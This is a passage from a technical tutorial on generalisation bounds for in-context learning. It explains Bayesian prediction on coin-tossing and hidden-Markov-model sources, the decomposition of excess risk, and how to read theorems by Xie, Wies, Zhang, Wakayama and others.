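# Generalisation bounds for in-context learning on sequences from latent processes

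## What an in-context learning bound measures

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to adapt its predictions to examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. For example, a model given five English words with their French equivalents and then a sixth English word will usually supply the French for the sixth. A generalisation bound for in-context learning is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the model's average error on new sequences. The limit depends on the length of the prompt, the richness of the model and the amount of training data.

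These theorems assume that a latent process generates each sequence. This process is an unobserved rule or parameter, drawn anew for each sequence, that governs its tokens. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives the example of a story about friends in a bar. After "ordered a", the next word should be "beer" or "cocktail", but without the bar as context, a predictor could just as well continue with "three-course menu". One value of the latent process (such as a context, a coin bias or a regression function) is a task, and the distribution of tasks is the task distribution, or the prior in Bayesian terms.

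The idea that training across many tasks produces this kind of inference is older than the current interest in prompts. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a network with memory, trained in this way, behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference, and that its memory holds the summary statistics the inference needs.

### Tokens, loss and training

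A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of W entries. Kong and colleagues put W between 30,000 and 100,000 for large language models. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each of the W possible next tokens. Most current models do this with a transformer, a network built around an operation called attention. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens up to that point. The weights are positive, add up to one, and depend on how well each earlier token matches the current one. A feed-forward network then transforms the result. The averaging matters most for the bounds because it turns a prompt of any length into a summary of fixed size.

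The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A model that gave it probability 1/4 loses two bits. If the true next-token distribution is p and the model outputs q, the expected loss splits in two:

expected loss = entropy of p + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy comes from the randomness of the source, so no model can avoid it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the model assigns heads a probability of 2/3, the expected loss is 0.785 bits, of which 0.722 is entropy and 0.063 is divergence. Only the divergence depends on the model, so a bound can leave out the entropy. The bound is then on the excess risk, which is the expected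 loss on new sequences minus the loss of a stated reference predictor, here one that knows p.

Training uses only a finite sample, so most of the theory studies the empirical risk minimiser, the member of the model class with the lowest average loss on the training sequences. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which may stop at a model with a higher average loss. Kong and colleagues note that their method can account for the difference by adding one more error term.

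### The coin example

Coin tossing includes every part of the problem and has an exact answer. For each training sequence, a generator picks a coin's bias θ, the probability of heads, uniformly between 0 and 1, then tosses the coin T times and records the results. The model trains on many such sequences, each from a new coin, without being given any coin's bias.

Suppose a new sequence has shown h heads in k tosses. For a known θ, that particular run of heads and tails has probability θ^h (1−θ)^(k−h). Averaging over the uniform choice of θ gives

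probability of the run = h! (k−h)! / (k+1)!

For the same run followed by one more head, replace h by h+1 and k by k+1, which gives (h+1)! (k−h)! / (k+2)!. The probability that the next toss is heads is the second quantity divided by the first:

(h+1)/(k+2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before any toss it gives 1/2. After three heads in four tosses it gives 2/3 rather than 3/4, because four tosses are weak evidence and the prior still pulls the prediction towards 1/2. It is also the Bayes predictor for these coins, which averages over all biases, weighting each by its posterior probability given the tosses. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that no predictor without access to the bias can have a lower expected log loss.

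The number (h+1)/(k+2) is the posterior mean of θ. A model that predicts the next toss as well as possible therefore outputs an estimate of the hidden bias, even though it was trained only on next-token prediction.

A transformer can learn the rule in practice. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a two-layer model with 116,736 parameters on 1.28 million sequences of 257 tosses. Its total loss over 256 predictions differed from the exact formula's by −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. The true difference cannot be negative, so the minus sign is sampling noise. Attention suits this task because, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, equal attention weights give the average h/k. The feed-forward part then has to learn the correction from h/k to (h+1)/(k+2).

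That correction depends on the prior. If every coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the predicted probability of heads after three heads in four tosses should be about 0.76, not 0.67. Feder and Urbanke trained a second model on such coins and tested both models on them. The second model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the first's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two exact Bayes predictors. So each network had learned the prior of its own training data, to within a few thousandths of a bit.

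### Two sample sizes

"Sample size" can mean the amount of training data or the length of the test prompt, and confusing the two can lead to misreading a theorem. The weights are learned from n training sequences of length T. The test prompt has k tokens, which are used to make one prediction and do not change the weights.

Training can teach a model what all sequences have in common, which for the coins is the uniform prior and hence the rule (h+1)/(k+2). However many training sequences it has seen, the model can learn more about a new coin's bias only from tosses of that coin. After k tosses, the posterior variance of the bias is at most 1/(4k), so a hundred tosses bring the standard deviation down to 0.05 or less.

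A prompt also cannot do everything that training can. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases and looked for a prefix that would make them optimal for a mixture of two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix did, but retraining all the weights worked. Prefixes fail because the posterior under a uniform prior has a single peak whatever the tosses, so it cannot concentrate on two separate biases.

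In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) write the total error under squared loss as the exact sum of a Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the trained model's excess risk over the Bayes predictor, and it shrinks with better training. The posterior variance does not depend on the model, but it shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

Notation varies widely between papers. Some draw each training sequence from a new task, while others draw several from each task, as *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) does with topics as tasks. Here, K is the number of distinct training tasks, s is the number of sequences per task, and n = Ks is the total number of training sequences.

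| Symbol | Meaning | Kong and colleagues | Wakayama and Suzuki | Feder and Urbanke | *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | training sequences | n | N | N | K × N |
| T | length of a training sequence | T | p | n | T |
| K | distinct training tasks | n | N | N | K |
| s | sequences per task | 1 | 1 | 1 | N |
| k | tokens or examples in the test prompt | T | k | t | T_p |
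| W | words in the vocabulary | W | none (outputs are real numbers) | d | – |

The letters N and T need the most care because their meanings differ between papers. N is the number of training prompts for Wakayama and Suzuki but the width of the transformer for Kong and colleagues. T is the number of task families for Wakayama and Suzuki, while for Kong and colleagues it is the length of both the training documents and the test prompts. A term that falls as Kong and colleagues' T grows is therefore a statement about prompt length. In the coin experiment, n = K = 1.28 million, s = 1, T = 257, W = 2, and k runs from 1 to 256.

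### The shape of the bound

Write F for the model class, meaning every predictor that some setting of the weights can produce. Most bounds then have the form

excess risk ≤ P(k) + A(F) + C(F, n, T)

The excess risk is at most the sum of a prompt-length term, an approximation error, and a complexity term that falls as the amount of training data grows.

P(k) is the error that remains even for the Bayes predictor because the prompt is finite. In the coin example, with no tosses, the best guess for the probability of heads is 1/2. Averaged over uniform biases, the loss from this guess is 0.28 bits higher than if the bias were known. This gap shrinks as k grows.

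A(F) is the excess risk of the best predictor in the class. If every predictor in the class looks only at the last toss, none can express (h+1)/(k+2), and more data will not reduce A(F). C(F, n, T) is the extra risk from choosing from a rich class using finite data, since some member may fit the training sequences well by luck. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) makes the corresponding point about trained networks, which behave like the Bayes predictor only if some setting of the weights represents it and training converges to that setting.

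A larger class lowers A and raises C. The trade is easy to see in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap, which in the common notation and without logarithms is of order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(nT) + 1/n

m is the number of features their simplified transformer computes from each example, d is the dimension of an example, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes predictor responds to changes in the prompt. Increasing m shrinks the first term but enlarges the second.

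Both effects show up in training runs. Feder and Urbanke also tried a harder source, whose 16 symbols encode pairs under a hidden table that changes with every sequence. Quadrupling the training data cut a two-layer model's gap to the Bayes predictor after 1,024 tokens only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the data cut an eight-layer model's gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The small model appears to be near a floor set by A, while more data was still reducing C for the large one.

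A comparison of two bounds should take into account their reference predictors, since one bound may be smaller only because its reference predictor is easier to match. Kong and colleagues compare the model with a predictor that is given the latent context, so their bound must include a prompt-length term. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap has no such term, because its reference predictor has the same uncertainty as the model.

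### Reading the guarantee

Many bounds hold "with probability at least 1−δ". The training sequences are random, and an unlucky draw could mislead any method, so the theorem allows for failure on a fraction δ of possible training sets. The simplest case is in Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. For a finite class of |F| classifiers and n independent examples, with probability at least 1−δ, every member's true error rate is within

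√{[log(2|F|) + log(1/δ)] / (2n)}

of its error rate on the sample. With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 this is 0.030. Making failure a hundred times rarer raises it only to 0.033. Confidence is cheap, then, and the size of the class usually matters more.

The δ refers to the draw of the training set, so δ = 0.05 means that the bound holds with probability at least 95 per cent over that draw, not that the model does well on 95 per cent of prompts. The excess risk in an in-context bound is an average over tasks and prompts, so the model can do badly on individual tasks while the bound still holds. Even the Bayes predictor, which is optimal on average, does worse on an exactly fair coin than a predictor that always outputs 1/2, at every prompt length. The bounds of Kong and colleagues and of Wakayama and Suzuki have no δ because they also average over training sets. *Towards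 Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* gives a high-probability bound, with log(1/δ) in its complexity term.

The rate of a bound is how fast it falls as the data grow. Halving the bound takes four times the data at a 1/√n rate and twice the data at a 1/n rate. Zhao shows the faster rate for the case where some member of the class makes no errors and the learner picks one with no errors on the sample. In that case, the bound for the million classifiers above is 0.0017 instead of 0.030. Constants are the fixed numbers that multiply the rate, and theorems about transformers often omit them, along with logarithmic factors. Without the constants, we can tell how a bound scales but can't calculate its value for a given model.

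Even with every constant known, an upper bound may be far larger than the true error, because it has to cover the worst case that its assumptions allow. The complexity term of Kong and colleagues, for example, grows roughly like the number of parameters divided by n. Their theorem does not cover the exact network that Feder and Urbanke trained on the coin model, but putting in that network's 116,736 parameters and 1.28 million training sequences, with a constant of one, gives about 0.13 bits. With a constant of three, the bound would exceed 0.28 bits, the excess risk of a predictor that ignores the prompt and always predicts 1/2, and so would be vacuous. Feder and Urbanke measured a divergence of 0.000012 bits per prediction between their network and the Bayes predictor, about ten thousand times smaller than 0.13. Dividing by the number of training tokens instead of sequences, where a theorem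 permits it, would still give a value about forty times larger than the measured divergence.

A bound can correctly predict the direction and rough form of the dependence. Wakayama and Suzuki fitted the Bayes gaps of small trained transformers with a curve of the form their theorem suggests, which has one term in nT and another in n. This curve explained 91 per cent of the variation, compared with 3 per cent or less for curves in n or T alone. They call this "order-level support" but do not treat it as evidence that their exponents or constants are tight.

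## Choosing a model of the latent process

In the coin example, the hidden quantity is the coin's bias, the tosses are independent given that bias, and the reference predictor either knows the bias or has to infer it. A theorem about text also has to specify what is hidden, how it generates the tokens, and which predictor the model has to match. The proof needs more assumptions as these choices get closer to real text.

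### Four families of process

Independent input–label pairs are the simplest choice. In Wakayama and Suzuki's version, the generator picks a type of task, such as linear regression, and then one function f of that type. It draws each input x independently and sets the label to f(x) plus noise. Given f, the order of the pairs carries no information, so a transformer can give every example the same attention weight without any loss. The log-probability of a prompt given f is also a sum of independent terms, which can be bounded with standard inequalities. This is a fair model of a prompt made of randomly chosen translation pairs, but a poor one of running text, where each word depends on the words before it. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* rejects it for that reason.

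In a Markov chain of order r, the next token depends only on the last r tokens, and the hidden quantity is the table of transition probabilities. Such a chain captures short-range patterns, such as "was" after "the weather", but with a vocabulary of W = 30,000 tokens and r = 2, the table has 900 million rows. Kong and colleagues point out that each r-token context occurs only T/W^r times on average in a document of T tokens. If every document has its own unstructured table, the error cannot fall faster than about W^r/T, however many other documents the model has trained on. Their model therefore adds structure by using one rule for all documents and a separate hidden context function for each.

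Dependence between neighbouring tokens also reduces the information in a sequence. A two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01 changes state only about ten times in 1,000 steps, so 1,000 tokens from it carry far less information than 1,000 independent ones. Proofs account for this with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) treats this effect separately from overfitting, which it measures by how much information the trained model contains about its training set. In experiments on short stories and on a time series, a longer context typically lowered the training loss more than the test loss, so the generalisation gap widened.

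In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state evolves as a Markov chain, and each token depends on the current state. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". Tokens reveal the state only partly, so a word from far back can still change the prediction, and the Bayes predictor has to use the whole history. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (Hao, Ye et al., 2025) replaces that history with a window of recent tokens under two conditions. The state transitions must have low rank d, and any two different beliefs about the state must imply token distributions that differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. A window of order γ^(−4) log(d/ε) tokens then brings the error below ε, so halving γ makes the window 16 times longer. If there are more states than tokens, which is plausible for language, a single token is not enough to distinguish the states.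 The second condition must then apply to blocks of m tokens, and a factor of W in the bound becomes W^m.

The most general choice lets each token depend on the task and on every earlier token. Language models train on data like this, but the proof can then use independence only between sequences, not within them. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* averages over the next token given its prefix, then over prefixes, then over topics. It relies on "ghost" sequences, auxiliary copies of the data that make the token-by-token average possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, treated the whole prefix as the state, which turns any sequence into a Markov chain. Their complexity term grows with the square root of that chain's mixing time. But a prefix always contains its first token, so by the usual definition such a chain does not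 mix, and it is worth checking which definition the theorem uses.

### Documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained on ordinary documents can use a prompt unlike any of them. In their setting, a task, which they call a concept, is the transition matrix θ of a hidden Markov model. To generate each document, they draw θ from the prior, then draw T tokens from that hidden Markov model.

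A prompt contains k examples, separated by a delimiter such as a new line. Each example has ℓ tokens, and the last token is the answer. (Xie and colleagues write n for k and k for ℓ.) All the examples use the same concept θ*, but each starts from a fresh hidden state. For example, a prompt might contain "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a nationality to an occupation, so a new name rarely follows "German" in training.

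The key assumption is that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. It is then the Bayes predictor for the training distribution, and the only question is whether the posterior settles on θ*. Apart from the prior, the weight of another concept θ relative to θ* is exp(k·r(θ)), where r(θ) is the log-likelihood ratio per example:

r(θ) = (1/k) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

As k grows, the limit of r(θ) is below

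ε_start + ε_delim − Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ)

The sum over the ℓ positions in an example measures the evidence in favour of θ*, where KL_j is the average divergence between the prediction for position j under the prompt distribution and the prediction under θ. The other two terms are penalties for the unnatural format. ε_start is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability of any starting state in training. ε_delim is at least twice the logarithm of the ratio of the largest probability of moving into a delimiter state under the other concepts to the smallest such probability under θ*.

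Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if the evidence exceeds the charges for every other concept. Each competitor's weight then shrinks exponentially, and as k goes to infinity the model's top answer becomes the one that a predictor with knowledge of θ* would give. The proof needs further conditions:

- Only special delimiter states produce the delimiter, and they produce nothing else.
- The starting states in the prompt are distributed much as states that follow a delimiter in training.
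- θ* is one of the training concepts.
- Under θ*, every transition and every token has positive probability.

If concepts vary continuously, some will be too close to θ* to satisfy the condition, but their predictions will be similar to those of θ*. With enough smoothness, the remaining excess error falls roughly as 1/ℓ.

The exact-fit assumption sets the terms A and C of the general bound to zero. The theorem does not include the training sample size n, so we cannot use it to determine how much data a model needs. It also gives a limit in k but no rate.

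### The GINC data

To test the idea on trained models, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic data set called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning). Each hidden state pairs an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality). There are ten of each, and a table gives the token for every pair. One property always produces the delimiter. The generator fills the other cells at random from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 tokens.

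At each step the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes according to the concept. There are five concepts, each a random 10 × 10 matrix of transition probabilities between properties. The training set has 1,000 documents, each 10,240 tokens long and generated from one concept. Test prompts contain 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and the correct answer is the most likely token under the prompt's concept.

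Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept, and in-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, so the mixture of concepts mattered. The models also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five.

The trained models did not reproduce the training distribution exactly, since exact copies would have given identical answers. With W = 50 and 64 examples of ten tokens, a 16-layer transformer answered 84.7 per cent of prompts correctly, while an LSTM, a recurrent network, answered 95.8 per cent correctly despite a slightly higher loss on held-out documents (1.35 against 1.33). Low average loss on documents evidently does not guarantee good predictions on prompts, which are very rare sequences under the training distribution.

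GINC also shows how strict the distinguishability condition is. With 100 hidden states, the rarest starting state has probability at most 1/100, so ε_start is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Because the entity seldom changes, the ratio in ε_delim is at least 81, which adds at least 2 log 81, or 8.8 nats. Each example must therefore supply more than 13.4 nats of evidence. A ten-token example supplies about 6 nats, by a rough estimate from how GINC draws its concepts. The condition is sufficient for in-context learning but far from necessary, since it very probably fails on GINC, the data set built to illustrate it, and the models still learned from their prompts.

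### A finite number of examples

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the infinite limit with finite sample sizes. They adapted the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which a learner must come within ε of the best error rate with probability at least 1−δ. In their version, training on n sequences produces a fixed model, and the prompt then supplies k examples of one task. The tasks are learnable in context if, for every ε and δ, some finite n and k are enough to bring the model's error rate within ε of the task's Bayes error rate, the lowest possible for a predictor that knows the task. The same fixed model must achieve this for every task in the set. Learning is efficient if n and k grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

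The training distribution can be any mixture of tasks that meets four assumptions:

- With enough training sequences, the model's next-token probabilities come within any chosen error of the true ones, after every possible prefix.
- Text on either side of a delimiter is nearly independent. For any two strings, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the joint probability to within a factor of c1, where c1 = 1 means exact independence.
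- Every token has probability above c2 after every prefix, under every task.
- Every task has prior probability at least c3, so there are at most 1/c3 tasks.

The central lemma compares a wrong task φ with the true one φ*. With probability at least 1−δ,

p(prompt | φ) / p(prompt | φ*) < exp(−(k/2) [KL − 8 log(1/(c1c2))])

once k exceeds 16 ℓ² log(1/δ) log²(1/c2) / KL². Here KL is the divergence between the two tasks over a whole example of ℓ tokens. The examples are independent draws, so their log-likelihood ratios add up, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum strays from its mean.

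After ruling out the wrong tasks, Wies and colleagues split the test inputs into two groups. Small errors in training and in task recognition do not change the model's choice when the best answer leads the runner-up by a clear margin. When the margin is small, choosing wrongly adds little error, because the Bayes error rate is also high there. The required k is polynomial in ℓ and in log(1/δ), and only logarithmic in 1/ε and 1/c3.

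A polynomial bound can still be large. No token's log-likelihood ratio can exceed log(1/c2), so KL is at most ℓ log(1/c2). The lemma then requires examples longer than eight tokens, and with δ = 0.05 its guarantee never applies to fewer than 48 examples. A larger vocabulary raises the required difference between tasks, because c2 must be below 1/W. With W = 30,000, two tasks must differ by more than 82 nats per example. The main theorem states a threshold eight times lower, but its proof relies on the lemma. The theorem also requires every task's margin to be at least 4(1−c1²). A margin cannot exceed 1, so c1 must be at least 0.87, which is a strong assumption about every pair of strings in a language.

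Unlike Xie and colleagues, Wies and colleagues include n, but only through the assumption that training succeeds. Zhang and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. It is much stronger than assuming a low average loss because it applies to every prefix, however rare.

### Identifying a task or learning one

The lemma still holds if someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt. Most of an example's tokens belong to the input, and these already help to identify the task. A flipped label changes the example's probability by a factor of at most 1/c2, which the threshold allows for. Wies and colleagues conclude from this that a model uses a prompt more to identify a task than to learn one. They cite 2022 experiments by Min and colleagues, in which random labels in the prompt barely reduced accuracy.

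The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Because the tasks form a finite list, all known from training, the model can learn from a prompt only which task it is. The theorem also leaves out the cases in which labels would matter most. Suppose that one task labels film reviews correctly and another reverses every label. The inputs are identical, so all the evidence is in a single token, which contributes at most log(1/c2), below the threshold of 8 log(1/(c1c2)). The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such pairs, and random labels would make the tasks impossible to tell apart. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the training distribution as an open question.

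For the coin with a uniform bias, the distinction between identifying and learning largely disappears, since identifying the bias means estimating it.

### Prompts that look unlike training documents

Both papers handle unnatural prompts by assuming a minimum probability for tokens or transitions, so that no prompt is impossible under the true task, and by using the delimiter to treat examples as nearly separate. This leaves a fixed penalty per example. The total penalty and the evidence both grow in proportion to k, the number of examples, so adding examples helps only if each one provides more evidence than its penalty. In this theory, longer examples can succeed where a larger number of short ones would not.

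Xie and colleagues tested the effect of example length on GPT-3 with a passage-completion task. Accuracy was 70.7 per cent with five long examples and 69.8 per cent with five short ones. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6 per cent, so prompt length alone did not explain the higher accuracy with long examples. Ten different short examples gave 71.4 per cent. The differences are in the expected direction but small.

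Neither paper derives the model's accuracy on such prompts from its training. Zhang and colleagues start from an average training error, but they have to assume that no prompt is more than κ times as likely at test time as in training, and κ multiplies the error. If the prompt is a string of unrelated examples joined by new lines, κ could be very large.

### Which predictor to compare with

Under cross-entropy loss, the excess risk over a predictor that knows the hidden task and the excess risk over the Bayes predictor, which must infer it, differ by exactly the prompt-length term:

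excess risk over the task-knowing predictor = excess risk over the Bayes predictor + P(k)

This holds because the Bayes prediction is the posterior average of the predictions for the individual tasks.

If a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], a model that predicts heads with probability (h+1)/(k+2) after h heads in k tosses has zero excess risk over the Bayes predictor at every prompt length. Its excess risk over a predictor that knows the bias is 0.106 bits after four tosses, 0.056 after ten and 0.007 after a hundred. The choice of baseline can also change the assessment of a real network. Feder and Urbanke's coin model would have an excess risk of about 0.012 bits per prediction over a predictor that knows the bias. That is a thousand times its gap to the Bayes predictor, and almost all of it would come from not knowing the bias.

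A bound that compares the model with a reference predictor that knows the task therefore needs a term that depends on prompt length, unless the model also receives the task as an input. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* writes the model's prediction as conditional on the topic, which can hide the need for this term, because a model in use has only the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues use a third reference, the single task that fits the whole prompt best. They show that the Bayes predictor's average loss over the k predictions exceeds this reference's by at most log(1/π)/k, where π is the prior probability of the best-fitting task. If every coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the bound is 1/k bits per toss. If biases are uniformly distributed, the bound is infinite because any single bias has prior probability zero, so continuous tasks need a different argument. The best-fitting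 task is also harder to match than the true task. For example, if any bias is possible, the best-fitting bias after three heads in four tosses is 0.75, which fits those tosses at least as well as the true bias does.

The loss function matters too. Xie et al. and Wies et al. count only wrong answers. If a coin with bias 0.8 has shown three heads in four tosses, the Bayes predictor and a predictor that knows the bias both guess heads. The Bayes predictor therefore has zero excess error, even though its cross-entropy is 0.063 bits higher than the other predictor's.

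| Paper | Hidden quantity | Process | Reference predictor | Loss | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | transition matrix | hidden Markov model | knows the task | wrong answers | assumed zero |
| Wies and colleagues | task from a finite set | any, nearly independent across delimiters | knows the task | wrong answers | assumed small |
| Zhang and colleagues | concept | general dependent | best task in hindsight | cross-entropy | bounded |
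| Wakayama and Suzuki | regression function | independent pairs | Bayes predictor | squared | bounded |
| Kong and colleagues | context function | structured Markov chain | knows the task | cross-entropy | bounded |
| *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* | topic | general dependent | knows the topic | cross-entropy | bounded |

### A checklist for reading a paper

- Is the set of tasks finite or continuous? A minimum prior probability for every task means that it is finite.
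- Does the test task have to come from the training distribution?
- Given the task, which tokens are independent? If none are, look for a mixing time, an observability constant or a limit on memory, and ask how large it would be for text.
- Does the reference predictor know the task, infer it, or choose it in hindsight? Check also whether the model itself receives the task.
- Does the loss score probabilities or only the top answer?
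- Is the excess risk an average over all positions in the prompt, or does it apply to the last prediction only?
- Do test prompts follow the training distribution? If they consist of separate examples, compare the evidence in one example with the charge for the format.
- Is the training error zero by assumption, small by assumption, or derived from n? If the paper derives it, see whether it holds on average or after every prefix.
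- Does every token need a minimum probability? That minimum is below 1/W, so put a realistic vocabulary into the bound before judging its size.

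## Computing the error that a short prompt leaves

Even a predictor that makes the best possible use of k tosses of a coin does worse than one that knows the coin's bias. This shortfall is the prompt-length term P(k). For a given task distribution, we can often calculate P(k) exactly, because the expected error splits into a part that depends on the model and a part that does not.

### Splitting the squared error

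Take a prompt of k input–output pairs followed by a new input x. The task is a function f, and the model has to predict f(x). Let M be the model's prediction and B the Bayes predictor's, which is the posterior mean of f(x). Then

(M − f(x))² = (M − B)² + 2(M − B)(B − f(x)) + (B − f(x))²

Now hold the prompt fixed and average over the tasks that could have produced it. M and B depend only on the prompt, so M − B stays constant, while B − f(x) averages to zero because B is the mean of f(x). The middle term vanishes. Averaging the rest over all prompts gives the identity on which Wakayama and Suzuki build their theory:

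expected squared error = E[(M − B)²] + E[Var(f(x) | prompt)]

The term E[(M − B)²] is the Bayes gap, and the remaining term is the average posterior variance. The variance does not depend on M, so no setting of the weights can change it. The gap is zero only when M equals B, so the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. The argument assumes nothing about transformers, and Wakayama and Suzuki need their simplified architecture only later, to bound the gap. If we score the prediction against a noisy label instead of f(x), the error also includes the variance of the noise.

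A longer prompt lowers the posterior variance on average, but a particular example can raise it. If coin biases are uniformly distributed, the posterior variance after five heads in five tosses is 0.0153. A tail on the sixth toss raises it to 0.0208, because the first five tosses were evidence of a strongly biased coin.

### Splitting the log loss

For next-token prediction, let p_θ be the distribution of the next token given the prompt and the task θ. Let p̄ be the Bayes predictor's distribution, which is the posterior average of the p_θ, and let q be the model's. If the next token is w, the model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the task by

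log [p_θ(w)/q(w)] = log [p_θ(w)/p̄(w)] + log [p̄(w)/q(w)]

Averaging over tasks, prompts and tokens gives

excess risk over the task-knowing predictor = I(θ; next token | prompt) + E[KL(p̄‖q)]

I(θ; next token | prompt), the conditional mutual information between the task and the next token, is the average number of bits by which knowing the task as well as the prompt would lower the loss. It corresponds to the posterior variance, and E[KL(p̄‖q)] corresponds to the Bayes gap. Since a divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p̄, the Bayes predictor minimises the expected log loss too. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove this for sequences with any kind of dependence between tokens in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*.

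Suppose a coin with a uniform prior on its probability of heads has shown three heads in four tosses. The Bayes prediction is 2/3, and a model that outputs the raw frequency, 3/4, has an extra expected loss of 0.025 bits on the next toss. The model's expected squared error in estimating the probability of heads is the posterior variance, 0.0317, plus the squared gap between the two predictions, (3/4 − 2/3)² = 0.0069, for a total of 0.0387.

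The mutual information terms also add up neatly along a sequence. By the chain rule, the sum of the first k of them is I(θ; first k tokens), the total information that those tokens carry about the task. The Bayes predictor's average excess loss over k predictions is therefore

I(θ; first k tokens) / k

The tokens cannot provide more information about the task than the task's entropy, so with N equally likely tasks, the total excess loss is at most log N, however long the sequence. Jeon and colleagues need no mixing-time assumption for this bound, because the chain rule holds whether or not the tokens are independent.

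### The coin, toss by toss

With a uniform prior, the posterior variance of the bias after h heads in k tosses is

(h+1)(k−h+1) / [(k+2)²(k+3)]

Every h from 0 to k is equally likely before the tosses. Summing (h+1)(k−h+1) over these values gives (k+1)(k+2)(k+3)/6, so the average posterior variance is

1 / [6(k+2)]

This is 1/12 before any toss, 1/72 after ten tosses and about 0.0016 after a hundred. The square roots give typical errors of 0.29, 0.12 and 0.04.

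The raw frequency h/k has an expected squared error of 1/(6k). Subtracting the expected posterior variance, 1/[6(k+2)], gives its Bayes gap, 1/[3k(k+2)]. At k = 10, the total error is 1/60, of which 1/72 comes from having too few tosses and 1/360 from using the wrong rule. At k = 100, the error from the wrong rule is only 2 per cent of the posterior variance, so a model with a crude prediction rule can look nearly optimal on long prompts.

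The total excess log loss, by contrast, keeps growing with k. For large k, the estimated bias has a squared error of about θ(1−θ)/k, and the divergence between two coins with nearby biases is about the squared difference in their biases divided by 2θ(1−θ). The excess loss on the next toss is therefore about 1/(2k) nats. Adding up 1/(2t) for t from 1 to k gives about ½ ln k nats, or ½ log₂ k bits. The full calculation gives about ½ log₂ k − 0.60 bits for large k.

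There is also a way to see this by counting. After k tosses we know the bias to within about 1/√k, so the tosses have picked out one of about √k distinguishable values, and the logarithm of √k is ½ log k. Jeon and colleagues generalise the idea with rate–distortion theory, which measures how much information a coarse description of something needs. For any tolerance ε, the average excess loss is at most

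(information needed to describe the task to within ε) / k + ε

where ε is itself measured as excess log loss. A finer description requires more information but leaves less error, so the best choice of ε balances the two. This handles continuous tasks, for which an exact description would need infinitely many bits.

If every coin has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the picture changes:

| Tosses k | Variance, uniform biases | Total excess log loss, uniform biases | Variance, biases 0.2 or 0.8 | Total excess log loss, biases 0.2 or 0.8 |
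|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 bits | 0.090 | 0 bits |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 1.23 bits | 0.0046 | 0.93 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 2.74 bits | below 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 bits |

The two-bias coins start with the larger variance, but it falls exponentially and is at most 0.09 × 0.8^k after k tosses. Their total excess log loss cannot exceed one bit, the information needed to identify the coin. With uniform biases, some other coins are always too close to the true one for k tosses to distinguish, so the error falls only like 1/k.

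### Regret against the best task in hindsight

Averages over tasks give little information about any particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bayes predictor with the best-fitting task on each sequence separately. They call the predictor's excess loss the regret, and they call the predictor itself Bayesian model averaging.

Their bound needs only a short argument. The Bayes predictor's probability for a whole sequence is a sum over tasks, and each task z contributes its prior probability π(z) times the probability of the sequence under z. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

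p̄(sequence) ≥ π(z) · p(sequence | z)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

total loss of the Bayes predictor ≤ total loss of task z + log [1/π(z)]

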